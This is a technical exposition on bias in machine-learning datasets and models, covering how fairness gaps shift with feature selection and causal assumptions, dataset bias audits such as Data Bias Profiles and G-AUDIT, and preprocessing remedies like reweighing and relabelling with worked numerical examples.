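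In the causal graph for the Adult income data, the direction of one arrow, between sex and occupation, was unresolved. When the arrow ran from sex to occupation, dropping features at random usually widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women; dropping working hours and marital status widened it by 15 percentage points. When the arrow ran from occupation to sex, every set of dropped features narrowed the gap, by up to 13 points. Someone's occupation cannot literally cause their sex, so the second graph is hard to accept. Monjezi and colleagues defend it by arguing that occupations shape how society perceives gender. But a developer who has only the data has no statistical reason to prefer the first graph.

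The selectors also had inconsistent effects. These are the most extreme changes in the gap that the search found for one common model type on the Adult data.

| Selector | Largest widening | Largest narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| SelectKBest | 23 points | 8 points |
| SelectFpr | 10 points | 1 point |
| SelectPercentile | 29 points | 44 points |

SelectFpr was the steadiest of the three here and on most of the other five datasets, but it mostly made results worse on Adult. None of the selectors was reliable when the researchers also changed how common the favourable outcome was, as might happen when a system is used in a new year or city.

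Removing the protected attribute also helped in some artificial datasets and hurt in others. For Adult, the gap narrowed by 13 points in one case and widened by 9 in another according to the paper's text, but its results table gives different figures, so the exact sizes are doubtful. On the six original datasets, without any causal graphs, removing the attribute narrowed the gap in five, while using SelectKBest to cut other features widened it in four. These changes were small, at most 9 points, but they suggest that keeping many features and letting the model use race or sex are separate choices, and the first has better support.

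The search looks for contradictions, so it can show that a piece of advice sometimes fails but not how often. It also assumes that no hidden cause affects two features at once, which is unlikely with real people. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025) likewise treats the effect of such practices as something to test separately in each field.

### Selecting features for accuracy and fairness together

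If a selector that looks only at accuracy can harm a small group, a developer can have it look at fairness too. *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2022) uses a method that imitates natural selection. Trying every combination is rarely practical, since even 20 features have more than a million possible subsets. A typical algorithm of this kind works as follows:

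1. Create perhaps 100 random subsets of the features, each written as a string of ones (keep) and zeros (drop).
2. Train a model on each subset, and measure its accuracy and the gap between groups on records kept out of training.
3. Discard any subset that another one beats on one measure and at least equals on the other.
4. Combine parts of the surviving strings to make new subsets, and flip a few digits at random.
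5. Repeat from step 2 until the results stop improving.

The result is a list of compromises. One subset might give 85% accuracy with a gap of 12 points, and another 84% with a gap of 5. A third, with 83% and a gap of 8, would be left off because the second is better in both respects. Someone still has to choose between the first two. If group B has few records, the algorithm may pick a subset whose small gap is due to chance, so the developer needs to do a final check on a further set of records.

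Developers can also build better features. BIFOLD's *In search for algorithmic fairness* describes work by Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan (2021), who extract unbiased information from biased features by applying transformations that people can understand. In the employment example, the employer could replace "has a gap" with "has a gap that followed a dismissal". If dismissals explain the poor results of the men with gaps, the model no longer needs sex as an input, because sex was useful only in the absence of this better feature. But the employer would have to ask applicants why they stopped working.

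### The legal objection

Letting a model change its decision based on a person's sex looks like direct discrimination, even if it helps women. It could also hurt them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe a firm that prefers male managers because its records show that women leave sooner. This preference is unlawful in the United States even if the records are right. Yet a model allowed to use sex would learn the same preference if the firm trained it on those records to predict who would stay.

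One reply is that builders can use the attribute to construct and test a model without including it in the inputs of the model that decides. The employer could train versions with and without sex, see that 400 women change from rejected to accepted, and replace the faulty feature for everyone. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) notes that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan go further and argue that regulators should require firms to disclose their algorithms but otherwise leave training unrestricted.

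This reply is convincing when builders use the attribute to find a bad feature. It is much weaker when they use the attribute to force equal selection rates, because that is the hidden method that penalised short-haired women. Lipton and colleagues argue that if the other features completely reveal sex, a model that reconstructs sex from them should be as legally suspect as one that uses it openly.

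### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that an organisation could check. It would need reliable outcomes for a sample of people that includes some it would normally reject. It could then train one model with the protected attribute, one without it, and one without it or its proxies, and compare which qualified people each model rejects. It should also test adding the feature that the attribute might be standing in for. If that feature prevents the same qualified people from being rejected, there is little reason to use race or sex in the decision. If no other feature does, removing the attribute leads to qualified people being rejected, and supporters of removal would have to defend that. None of the studies described here ran this comparison on a system in use. The admissions results come from simulations, Lipton and colleagues altered their labels, and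 Monjezi and colleagues generated most of their data.

Even a clear result would not persuade everyone. Some people think it is wrong to judge a defendant by a parent's arrest, however much that improves the prediction, and they may also object to using race, even when that helps the defendant.

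## How a dataset is tested, and which bias does the most harm

An organisation needs outcomes it can trust to settle an argument about its inputs, but it usually has only its existing records. It can run a dataset fairness test on those records, though testers have no agreed procedure. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review of public collections of medical scans, found no established checklist for judging such data, so the reviewers adapted three sets of criteria written for other purposes.

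### Testing the lender's records

The lender could check its 48,000 loan records in this order:

1. Name the groups and the harm. The lender wants to avoid refusing people in group B who would repay, so it looks for anything that makes good borrowers in that group look bad. It should also test combinations of attributes. The British police software made far more false matches for Black women than for Black men, and a test by ethnicity alone would have hidden this.
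2. Compare each group's share of the records with its share of the people the model will judge. If group B supplies 20% of applicants but only 5% of records, it is under-represented.
3. Compare the label rates. A gap may be real, so it only suggests where to look next.
4. Check the quality of the labels in each group. The lender could draw 200 loans marked "defaulted" from each group and have someone reread the original files without knowing the borrower's group. If 10 labels turn out to be wrong in group A and 30 in group B, the error rates are 5% and 15%, and chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 files from each group, the same rates would mean one error against three, which proves nothing.
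5. Measure proxy strength, the AUC of a classifier that predicts the group from the other features.
6. Compare how often each feature is blank in each group and for each label. Count the people who have no label at all, such as the applicants the lender refused.
7. Write down the results, including any check that nobody could carry out.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out that comparing shares requires a good estimate of the population the system will be used on. The lender has a list of its applicants, though it omits people who expected a refusal and never applied. A company that sells a diagnostic program to hospitals in many countries may have no comparable list.

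Rereading files is probably the most useful of these checks and the most expensive. It fails when the file contains only the original decision-maker's opinion, because an interviewer's notes leave out what the interviewer ignored. The tester then needs a second measurement of the same thing, such as the blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues used alongside medical costs.

A model can learn from missing values, which are easy to overlook. A missing blood test result, for example, may mean that no doctor thought the patient needed the test. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) examined 34,386 intensive care records and measured how easily a model could detect various attributes of the patients. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature. A model that relies on missing values may fail in a hospital whose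 staff order tests differently. Rotterdam's welfare model had a similar weakness if the field for age at first childbirth was blank for men.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, modelled on those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The people who created a dataset answer standard questions: why they collected it, whom it includes and leaves out, where the labels came from, how they cleaned the data, and which uses they advise against. Later users can then see, for example, that "default" meant something different before a policy change. However, a datasheet cannot reveal a bias that its writers never noticed. Many datasets are also poorly documented. The reviewers of abdominal scan datasets rated seven kinds of bias as low, moderate or high risk, and entered "not available" wherever the documentation was too thin to judge.

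### The Data Bias Profile

Most such documentation consists of words. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes adding a few numbers, which it calls a Data Bias Profile. The numbers cover under-representation, label bias and proxies, and a developer can calculate them from the dataset alone. If group A is the historically advantaged group and group B the disadvantaged one, the simplest is

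representation difference = A's share of the records − B's share of the records

In the Adult income data, 68% of the people are men and 32% are women, so the representation difference is 0.36. About half of American adults are women, so a representative sample would score close to 0.

Proxy strength for sex in the same data is 0.935, which is unsurprising because one of the features records whether someone is a husband or a wife.

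The measure of label bias is less obvious. The developer trains an ordinary model to predict the label, then checks how well its scores separate people with favourable labels from people with unfavourable ones. Write AUC(A, B) for the chance that a random person from group A with a favourable label scores higher than a random person from group B with an unfavourable one. Then

separation difference = ½ × {[AUC(A, B) − AUC(B, A)] + [AUC(A, A) − AUC(B, B)]}

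Wrong labels should make a group's members harder for a model to classify. If selectors reject some strong applicants from group B, those people resemble the successful applicants but are labeled unsuccessful, so the model cannot tell the two apart.

The earlier college example shows how well this works. Suppose the selectors wrongly rejected 100 qualified applicants from group B, chosen at random. A model that can tell the groups apart then gives qualified applicants a score of 1.0 in group A and 0.8 in group B, and unqualified applicants a score of 0. In group B, 100 of the 600 people labeled "rejected" score 0.8, the same score as everyone labeled "admitted". With ties counted as half, AUC(B, B) is (500 + 50)/600, or 0.92. The other three AUCs are 1, so the separation difference is 0.04.

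But if all 100 came from one district and the model has district as a feature, it gives them a score of 0. It then separates the labels perfectly in both groups, so the separation difference is 0. The measure can detect random mistakes against a group, but it misses prejudice that follows a consistent rule, which is probably more common.

It can also raise a false alarm. Suppose every label in the lender's records is correct, but the features predict repayment less well for seasonal workers, most of whom belong to group B. The separation difference will be positive even though nobody has treated anyone unfairly. The paper accepts that it may be impossible to tell a biased dataset from one that correctly records a difference between groups.

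The researchers tested the three measures by adding each kind of bias to the same datasets. Each measure rose with its own kind of bias and stayed fairly steady when they added the others. The main exception was the COMPAS data, where flipping labels barely moved the separation difference. The researchers offer no thresholds, so a developer can use a profile to compare datasets but not to decide whether a dataset passes.

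Even so, a profile can help a developer choose a remedy. Adult had considerable label bias and strong proxies when the researchers compared married people with everyone else. Folktables, the newer census data that Ding and colleagues released to replace Adult, had little of either when the researchers compared white people with everyone else. They then removed the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute from each dataset, which made the model much fairer on Adult but hardly changed it on Folktables.

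### Adding bias on purpose

In the same paper, the researchers tested which kind of bias does the most harm. They used seven datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a dataset on crime in American communities, the employment task from Folktables, a collection of chest X-rays, and Fitzpatrick17k, which contains photographs of skin conditions. They altered only the training data, either by removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group at random, or by changing 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They trained each model ten times.

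The table gives the average gap in true positive rates between the two groups, which equal opportunity requires to be zero. The models were logistic regressions (a simple kind of formula) for the tables of records and neural networks for the images.

| Dataset and groups | Original data | Whole group removed | A fifth of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
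| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

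On the Adult dataset, the original model correctly identified 61% of the high-earning men and 53% of the high-earning women, a gap of 8 percentage points. Removing 80% of the women from the training data widened the gap to only 9 points. Removing all of them widened it to 21 points, and so did changing a fifth of the women's favourable labels to unfavourable. Few women in Adult have a favourable label, so changing fewer than 300 labels widened the gap as much as deleting roughly 12,000 records.

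Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, sex in Adult and the chest X-rays. It narrowed the gap for marital status in Adult. Flipping all the labels widened the gap in every comparison except COMPAS.

The ranking is less consistent with other models. When the researchers used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, removing every woman from Adult widened the gap to 0.30, while flipping a fifth of the labels widened it to 0.20. Any such comparison depends on how many people are removed and how many labels are flipped, because there is no natural way to equate the two. But datasets rarely leave out a group completely. With 80% of the women removed, the gap on Adult was at most 0.12 for any of the three types of model the researchers tried, compared with at least 0.18 when a fifth of the labels were flipped.

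The researchers also combined the two kinds of damage. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, including the disadvantaged group in the training data was often no better for fairness than leaving it out. It was clearly worse for marital status in the Adult dataset, where leaving the group out made the gap 0.13 smaller. Most of the other differences were too small to separate from chance. Still, collecting more records about a group from the same prejudiced source may not help the group and could make the results less fair.

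### Why strong proxies make wrong labels worse

Proxy strength, shown in the last column of the table, explains much of the variation. Flipping all the labels produced gaps of 0.48 or more where proxies were very strong, with an AUC above 0.9, but gaps of 0.15 or less where they were weak, as in COMPAS and Folktables.

In the Adult dataset, a model can work out who is a woman from the other features. When all the favourable labels for women are wrong, it learns that women have low incomes and that men's incomes depend on their jobs and education. The share of high-earning women it identified fell from 53% to 5%, while the share for men fell only from 61% to 60%.

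A model trained on COMPAS has more trouble telling Black and white defendants apart, so the wrong labels affect its predictions for both. When the researchers changed every "did not reoffend" label for Black defendants to "reoffended", the share of Black non-reoffenders the model correctly identified fell from 68% to 7%. For white non-reoffenders, it fell from 85% to 22%. The gap between the groups hardly changed, so a tester who measured only the gap would have missed how much worse the model had become for both.

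These results give some support to people who want designers to remove proxies. As the researchers removed, one by one, the features in the Adult dataset most closely correlated with sex, flipped labels had less and less effect on the gap. But the COMPAS results suggest that weakening the proxies may partly spread the harm of wrong labels across both groups instead of preventing it.

### How far the result reaches

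The paper's "unbiased" test sets are only random samples of the original data. If the police were already more likely to arrest Black people who reoffended, the COMPAS test labels contain that bias too. The experiments therefore measure only the harm from bias added to the original data.

Some of the test sets were also very small. German Credit has 1,000 records, and the researchers tested on a tenth of them. If the test set matched the dataset's proportions, about 19 of those 100 people were 25 or younger, and about 11 of them had good credit. Changing the decision for one of those 11 people would change the gap by 9 percentage points. An effect of removing young people could easily go unnoticed in a sample this small.

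The choice of tasks matters more. A model trained only on men can predict women's incomes fairly well if education and occupation matter in similar ways for both. But face recognition software has to learn which details distinguish one Black woman from another, and photographs of white men may not contain much of that information. None of the seven datasets involves recognising faces, so the result does not contradict the view that missing faces caused the gaps in that field.

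The closest test used skin photographs. Removing everyone with very dark skin from the training data lowered the true positive rate for that group only slightly, from 61% to 58%. But the task was to identify whether a condition was a tumour, which is much coarser than a full diagnosis, and Daneshjou and colleagues found that training on more varied photographs with reliable diagnoses closed the performance gap between light and dark skin.

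The researchers warn against using their result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. If a developer has only a few reliable records from a disadvantaged group, the researchers advise using those records to test the model before using them to train it. This seems right, since a model's failures for a group can go unnoticed when the test data contain hardly anyone from that group.

### When the missing people are not typical

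Removing people at random leaves the rest of the group typical, but people are rarely missing from a dataset at random. A lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, and weaker candidates from one group may be less likely to apply for a job. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) tested several such patterns in *No evaluation without fair representation*.

They started with real records in which the groups had similar results: 649 Portuguese school students and two online university courses with 7,040 and 7,632 students. Boys and men did slightly worse, so they served as the disadvantaged group. Legast and colleagues treated these records as the truth, added bias to the training data, and tested the models on untouched records. To imitate label bias, they lowered the scores of the disadvantaged group before applying the pass mark. They removed people in three ways:

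- at random from the disadvantaged group
- from the disadvantaged group, with lower scorers more likely to go
- from both groups, dropping successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other

Label bias again did the most damage to both accuracy and fairness. Random removal had almost no effect beyond making the dataset smaller. The two skewed patterns also did little harm on the university courses, as long as the features were informative. When the researchers cut the features from 17 to 9, keeping mostly background facts such as region and previous education, both patterns made the models noticeably less fair. A model with informative features can learn from the remaining students what leads to a pass, but a model without them relies more on the student's sex, which is misleading in skewed records.

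The number of people missing from a group matters less than which people are missing and whether the features are good enough to compensate. A lender with few features and no outcomes for refused applicants has more reason to worry about bias than one with a small but typical sample of group B.

Legast and colleagues also found that dropping the disadvantaged group from the training data could make a model fairer when skewed selection had made it less fair, as long as enough records remained. This depends on their assumption that the groups are really alike. If a short time in a job means something different for seasonal workers, a lending model trained without them will apply the wrong rule to them.

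They then compared tests on the true records with tests on records that had the same bias as the training data. Wrong labels distorted accuracy and equalized odds but not statistical parity, because that measure does not use the label. Leaving people out of the records distorted all five measures. When the labels were wrong, some models whose decisions came closest to the truth scored poorly on the biased records, as the fair model did in the college example.

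### Changing only the protected attribute

A tester who doesn't trust the recorded outcomes can instead change the protected attribute in each person's record, run the model on both versions, and count how often the decision differs. Themis, a program that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2017, generates such pairs automatically. The experiments that swapped names on CVs used the same idea.

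Changing only the protected attribute often isn't enough to reveal bias. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated hiring program that has only two inputs, years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college, where a lower number is better. The program hires everyone from a college ranked 5 or better, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5. Ethnicity is not an input, so changing it cannot change the decision.

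In the simulated population, however, members of one ethnic group attend colleges ranked five places lower than they otherwise would. An applicant from outside that group with 12 years of experience and a college ranked 15 gets a result of −3, and the program hires them. If the same applicant had belonged to that group, their college would have ranked 20, the result would have been −8, and the program would have rejected them. When Akash and colleagues changed college rank along with ethnicity, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants, or 7.5%.

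Their method then looks for simple rules that describe where the changes occur. One rule covered 301 of the 2,250 cases, all with 12 to 15 years of experience and colleges ranked from about 15 to 17. This is more useful to an employer than a single overall percentage because it shows which applicants' files to reread.

The weakness is that the tester has to know which other features to change and by how much. In the simulation, the researchers knew that ethnicity was worth exactly five places. With real people, this is usually uncertain. Monjezi and colleagues could not determine from the Adult data whether sex influences occupation or the reverse, so someone testing a model trained on Adult would have to decide whether to change a person's job along with their sex. The test misses the effect of proxies if the tester changes too little, and it may count a reasonable use of a feature as discrimination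 if the tester changes too much.

Nor can the test establish that a decision is correct. A model that refuses everybody passes perfectly.

### Comparing people who have a match

*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that pairs similar real people from different groups, instead of inventing a second version of each person. The tester trains a model on the training data and uses it to predict a probability for everyone in the test data. For each person, the tester then looks among the most similar people for someone with the opposite protected attribute. People who have such a partner form a matched test set, and the rest form an unmatched one.

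One criticism of random test sets is that they repeat the imbalances of the past, some of which may not continue. On the Adult dataset, the gap in true positive rates between men and women was 23 percentage points in the full test set and 3 points among matched people. The gap in selection rates fell from 19 points to zero. On this evidence, the model treats men and women with comparable records much the same.

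But only 19% of the people in the test set had a match. The other 81% include men in well-paid jobs that hardly any women held in 1994. If discrimination kept women out of those jobs, matching removes the evidence of it. Peng and colleagues instead treat the unmatched people as likely victims of discrimination by the model, which risks finding discrimination where there is none, because someone may lack a match for many other reasons.

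The matching may also produce part of the result by itself. Peng and colleagues match people using a model that predicts the same label as the model under test. People with similar predictions from one are likely to get similar predictions from the other, so nearly equal selection rates follow almost automatically. In all eight comparisons, across six datasets, the gap in selection rates among matched people fell to zero. The gap in true positive rates is a better guide because it also depends on the recorded outcomes. It fell in seven comparisons but rose by half in the eighth, which compared racial groups in a survey of medical care.

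They suggest reporting measured unfairness as a curve that shows how it grows as the test set includes more unmatched people, instead of as one number. Organisations could then see how much their result depends on who applies in future.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports a gap of 8 points between the sexes on the original Adult data, while Peng and colleagues report 23 for the same dataset, groups and measure. The two papers prepared the data differently and may have used different models, so a figure for this gap means little unless it is reported with the data preparation and the model used.

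### Shortcuts in medical data

In all these tests, the tester first chooses a protected attribute. In medical data, the cause of an unfair result may be something nobody thought to test, such as the camera. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a dataset of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic used a different imaging system and often placed a ruler beside the tumour. A model can learn to associate rulers and that clinic's picture quality with cancer, and then fail when a patient takes the photograph with a phone.

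Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT to find such shortcuts. ICT&health reported on it in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026). G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method that worked only on images, to text and tables.

G-AUDIT calculates two numbers for each attribute. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

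utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

Here H measures uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose half of 100 photographs show cancer, and a ruler appears in 40 of the 50 cancer photographs and 10 of the others. Without knowing whether a photograph contains a ruler, the uncertainty about cancer is 1 bit. The chance of cancer is 80% if there is a ruler and 20% if there isn't. Either way, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the ruler's utility is 0.28. The tool also adjusts this figure for the number of categories an attribute has.

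Detectability is how well a model can identify the attribute from the image alone. The tool measures it by training a separate model to do this and testing that model on images kept out of training. An attribute is dangerous when it is both easy to detect and strongly linked to the diagnosis. A ruler that appears equally often with and without cancer doesn't help a model predict cancer, and a link between cancer and the patient's home town does no harm if nothing in the image reveals the town.

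Drenkow and colleagues ran G-AUDIT on a public collection of 25,331 skin images with labels for malignant and benign conditions. These are some of the results.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size ranked highest, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. The researchers had resized all the images to the same size before the test, but a model could still detect the original height. To estimate the possible harm, they added an artificial mark with a similar link to the label, trained a diagnostic model, and tested it on images where the link was reversed. Its AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since few hospitals would have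 exactly the opposite pattern.

They also tested 5,201 extracts from medical notes, labelled for whether the doctor's wording stigmatised the patient. In two of the three tasks, the doctor's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. This does not rule out bias by race or sex, because specialty can act as a proxy for both. All the patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were female, and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black.

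An attribute can score high without being a shortcut. Age is linked to skin cancer, so a model may have good reason to use it, and a doctor has to judge each case. The tool can test only recorded attributes, so it would miss the rulers unless the dataset noted which photographs contained one. Its results also depend on the diagnoses being right. In the skin test, the researchers left out every image with a missing attribute, even though their own work on intensive care records shows that missing values can be shortcuts.

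The zero for skin colour means that skin colour in this collection gave almost no information about whether a condition was malignant, so using it would have done little to improve a model's predictions. A model trained on these images could still make many more mistakes on dark skin, and G-AUDIT would not detect them because it doesn't compare a diagnostic model's accuracy between groups.

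## Methods that compensate for biased data

An organisation that finds bias in its training data can seldom replace the data with a correct set. It can instead try to offset the bias by changing the records or their weights before training. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) lists 123 publications on such methods.

With these methods, an organisation can repair its data and then train almost any kind of model. Most of the methods need race or sex only to prepare the training data, so the finished model can make decisions without either as an input. Early results also looked good. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) tested resampling on the Adult income data. An ordinary decision tree predicted high incomes for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. Removing sex from the inputs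 left the gap at 16.7 points. Resampling the training data cut it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell only from about 86% to 84%. The model trained on resampled data still had sex as an input, but the results without it were very similar.

One small dataset is enough to compare the methods. Suppose a lender has 100 records. Group A has 60 of them, and 36 of those have the favourable label "repaid". Group B has the other 40, and 12 of those have the favourable label. The favourable rate is 60% for group A and 30% for group B.

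### Relabelling borderline cases

Kamiran and Calders's most direct method changes some of the labels:

1. Train an ordinary model on the records and use it to score everyone.
2. List the people in group B with unfavourable labels, starting with the highest score.
3. List the people in group A with favourable labels, starting with the lowest score.
4. Change the labels of the first M people on each list, and train the final model on the result.

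The number of changes in each group is

M = gap × (size of A × size of B) ÷ total

In the example, this is 0.30 × 60 × 40 ÷ 100 = 7.2, which the method rounds up to 8. Afterwards, 28 of the 60 people in group A (47%) and 20 of the 40 in group B (50%) have favourable labels. The total number of favourable labels stays at 48, which suits a bank that can make only a limited number of loans. The method picks borderline cases because changing them should reduce the final model's accuracy least.

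### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing leaves every label alone and makes some records count for more in training. Each record gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually have it.

| Group and label | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
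|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, favourable | 36 | 0.288 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| A, unfavourable | 24 | 0.312 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
| B, favourable | 12 | 0.192 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| B, unfavourable | 28 | 0.208 | 0.28 | 0.743 | 20.8 |

After weighting, favourable outcomes make up 48% of each group. In training, a mistake about a reliable borrower in group B counts twice as much as a mistake about a reliable borrower in group A.

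*BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that reweighing is useful only if the training program can use weights. Otherwise the lender can resample, copying some records and deleting others until the four counts are about 29, 31, 19 and 21. It can choose these records at random or start with the borderline cases, where Kamiran and Calders think prejudice is most likely to have decided the outcome. Starting with the borderline cases produced the 3.3-point gap on the Adult data.

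### Synthetic records and repaired features

Copying records adds no new people to the data. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) introduces Fair-SMOTE, a method that creates artificial records until every combination of group and label is equally common. In the example, each combination would have 36 records. In group B, 24 of the 36 favourable records would be artificial and derived from the same 12 real people, so if those 12 are unusual, the artificial records will be too. Fair-SMOTE also deletes real records whose labels it classifies as biased.

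In 2015, Feldman and colleagues proposed repairing the features. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this method as changing the values of features while keeping people in the same order within their group. Suppose a man with more experience than 75% of men has worked for 14 years, and a woman with more experience than 75% of women has worked for 8. The repair might record both as having 11 years. Like the adjusted proxies described earlier, the repaired feature reveals less about group membership. But an employer has to know an applicant's sex to rank them among men or women, so this method uses a protected attribute for new applicants too.

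### Correcting for an assumed bias

A lender that is willing to say how the bias arose can calculate a correction from that account. Blum and Stangl consider a labeller who wrongly marks some reliable borrowers in group B as defaulters, at random, and makes no mistakes about group A. They also assume that both groups truly repay at the same rate. The favourable records in group B should then get the weight

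(36 ÷ 24) ÷ (12 ÷ 28) = 3.5

Group B's favourable cases now count as 42 against 28 unfavourable ones, so its rate is 60%, the same as group A's. Reweighing made the rates equal at 48% by raising group B's rate and lowering group A's.

The lender does not have to assume equal repayment rates if it has evidence about the labeling mistakes. In the earlier check, it reread 200 "defaulted" files from group B and found that 15% of the labels were wrong. Suppose group B has 1,000 records, 400 marked "repaid" and 600 marked "defaulted". About 90 of the 600 actually repaid, which brings the number of repayers to about 490. If the mistakes were random, the model's estimates for group B are too low by a constant factor, and the lender should multiply them by 490/400, or 1.225. An applicant's estimate of 0.60 then rises to 0.735, which passes the threshold of 0.7.

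This correction never changes the order of applicants within a group. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proved that several kinds of random bias, including missing records, also preserve this order. In such cases the model still ranks the people in group B correctly, so the lender only needs the right threshold for them.

### What the methods assume

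Each method is correct only if the bias arose in a particular way.

| Method | Assumption about the bias |
|---|---|
| Relabelling | The groups deserve equal rates, the wrong labels are among the borderline cases, and the total number of favourable labels is right |
| Reweighing and random resampling | The groups deserve equal rates, the labels are right, and some combinations of group and label are too rare or too common in the records |
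| Resampling borderline cases | The groups deserve equal rates, and prejudice decided the borderline cases |
| Fair-SMOTE | Bias comes from which data people collected and how they labelled them, and equal numbers in every combination would offset it |
| Repairing features | People with the same rank in their own groups are equally deserving |
| Correcting for an assumed bias | The mistakes or omissions are random within a group, and their rate is known or can be worked out from group A |

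Most of these methods assume that the groups should have equal rates, but the records cannot show whether this is true. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B really did repay, all the original labels in the example were correct, and relabelling made 16 of them wrong.

### When a fairness constraint recovers the best rule

A developer can also leave biased data unrepaired and constrain the training instead. Blum and Stangl proved that an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best rule from biased labels. The constraint works because a model can no longer reduce its errors on mislabelled records by rejecting all of group B. It would have to reject all of group A as well, which would cause far more errors.

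This deterrent depends on the size of group A. Write r for group B's share of the population, η for how often even the best rule is wrong, and ν for the share of group B's favourable labels that the labeller has changed. The constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Suppose the best rule is wrong 30% of the time and the labeller has changed 60% of group B's favourable labels. If group B makes up a quarter of the population, the left side is 0.19, so the constraint works despite the many wrong labels. If group B makes up half, it is −0.02, and the model with the fewest errors on the records rejects everybody in both groups.

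Blum and Stangl also considered records that are missing instead of mislabelled. The table shows which remedies can recover the best rule if conditions like the one above hold.

| Remedy | Favourable records from group B missing | Favourable labels in group B changed | Both, possibly with unfavourable records missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
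| Reweighting group B to match group A | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong because it also compares false positive rates. If the model correctly approves someone whose label is wrongly unfavourable, the approval counts as a false positive, and only group B has such people.

Reweighting can fail when two biases cancel out in the label rates. Suppose group B has 400 people, of whom 100 are qualified, and group A has the same rate of 25%. Two thirds of the unqualified people in group B never enter the records, which leaves 100 of them, and the labeller marks half of the group's qualified people as unqualified. The records for group B then contain 200 people, 50 of them with a favourable label. The rate is still 25%, as in group A, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the qualified people in group B have the wrong label. A dataset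 test that compared label rates would also miss both biases.

Sharma and Deshpande proved that recovery fails whenever Blum and Stangl's conditions don't hold. They also found conditions under which a statistical parity constraint recovers the best rule. Blum and Stangl had dismissed that constraint because of one example, in which missing records distorted statistical parity, though wrong labels alone don't distort it.

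Recovering the best rule means getting the yes-or-no decisions right. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022), which tests the theorem by discarding favourable records, points out that the underlying probabilities may still differ from the best ones. A lender that sets interest rates by each applicant's score could therefore approve the right people in group B but overcharge them. All these results also depend on the bias being random, which it was not in the college example, where the selectors rejected a single district.

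### Comparisons scored on the original labels

For years, researchers compared the methods by training on repaired data and testing on ordinary held-out records. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 17 methods and settings, eight prediction tasks and seven kinds of model. The tasks came from five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They counted how often a method made a statistically significant difference:

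- Predictions got worse on a given measure of performance in 53% of cases, and accuracy in particular fell in 66%.
- Fairness improved in 46% of cases.
- Both performance and fairness got worse in 25% of cases.

Even the most successful method beat the others in only 30% of cases. Reweighing harmed predictions least often, in 27% of cases, probably because it doesn't alter any features or labels. At the other extreme, learning fair representations badly harmed predictions in 89% of cases. This method replaces the features with a version that hides group membership.

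Fair-SMOTE was among the three methods that most often made predictions worse. This contradicts the paper that introduced it, which found it better than two other methods and concluded that fairness need not make a model perform worse. But that paper's claim of better performance was based on the true positive rate and one related measure, while Chen, Zhang and colleagues used 11 measures. A method that approves more people can easily raise its true positive rate while becoming less accurate in other ways.

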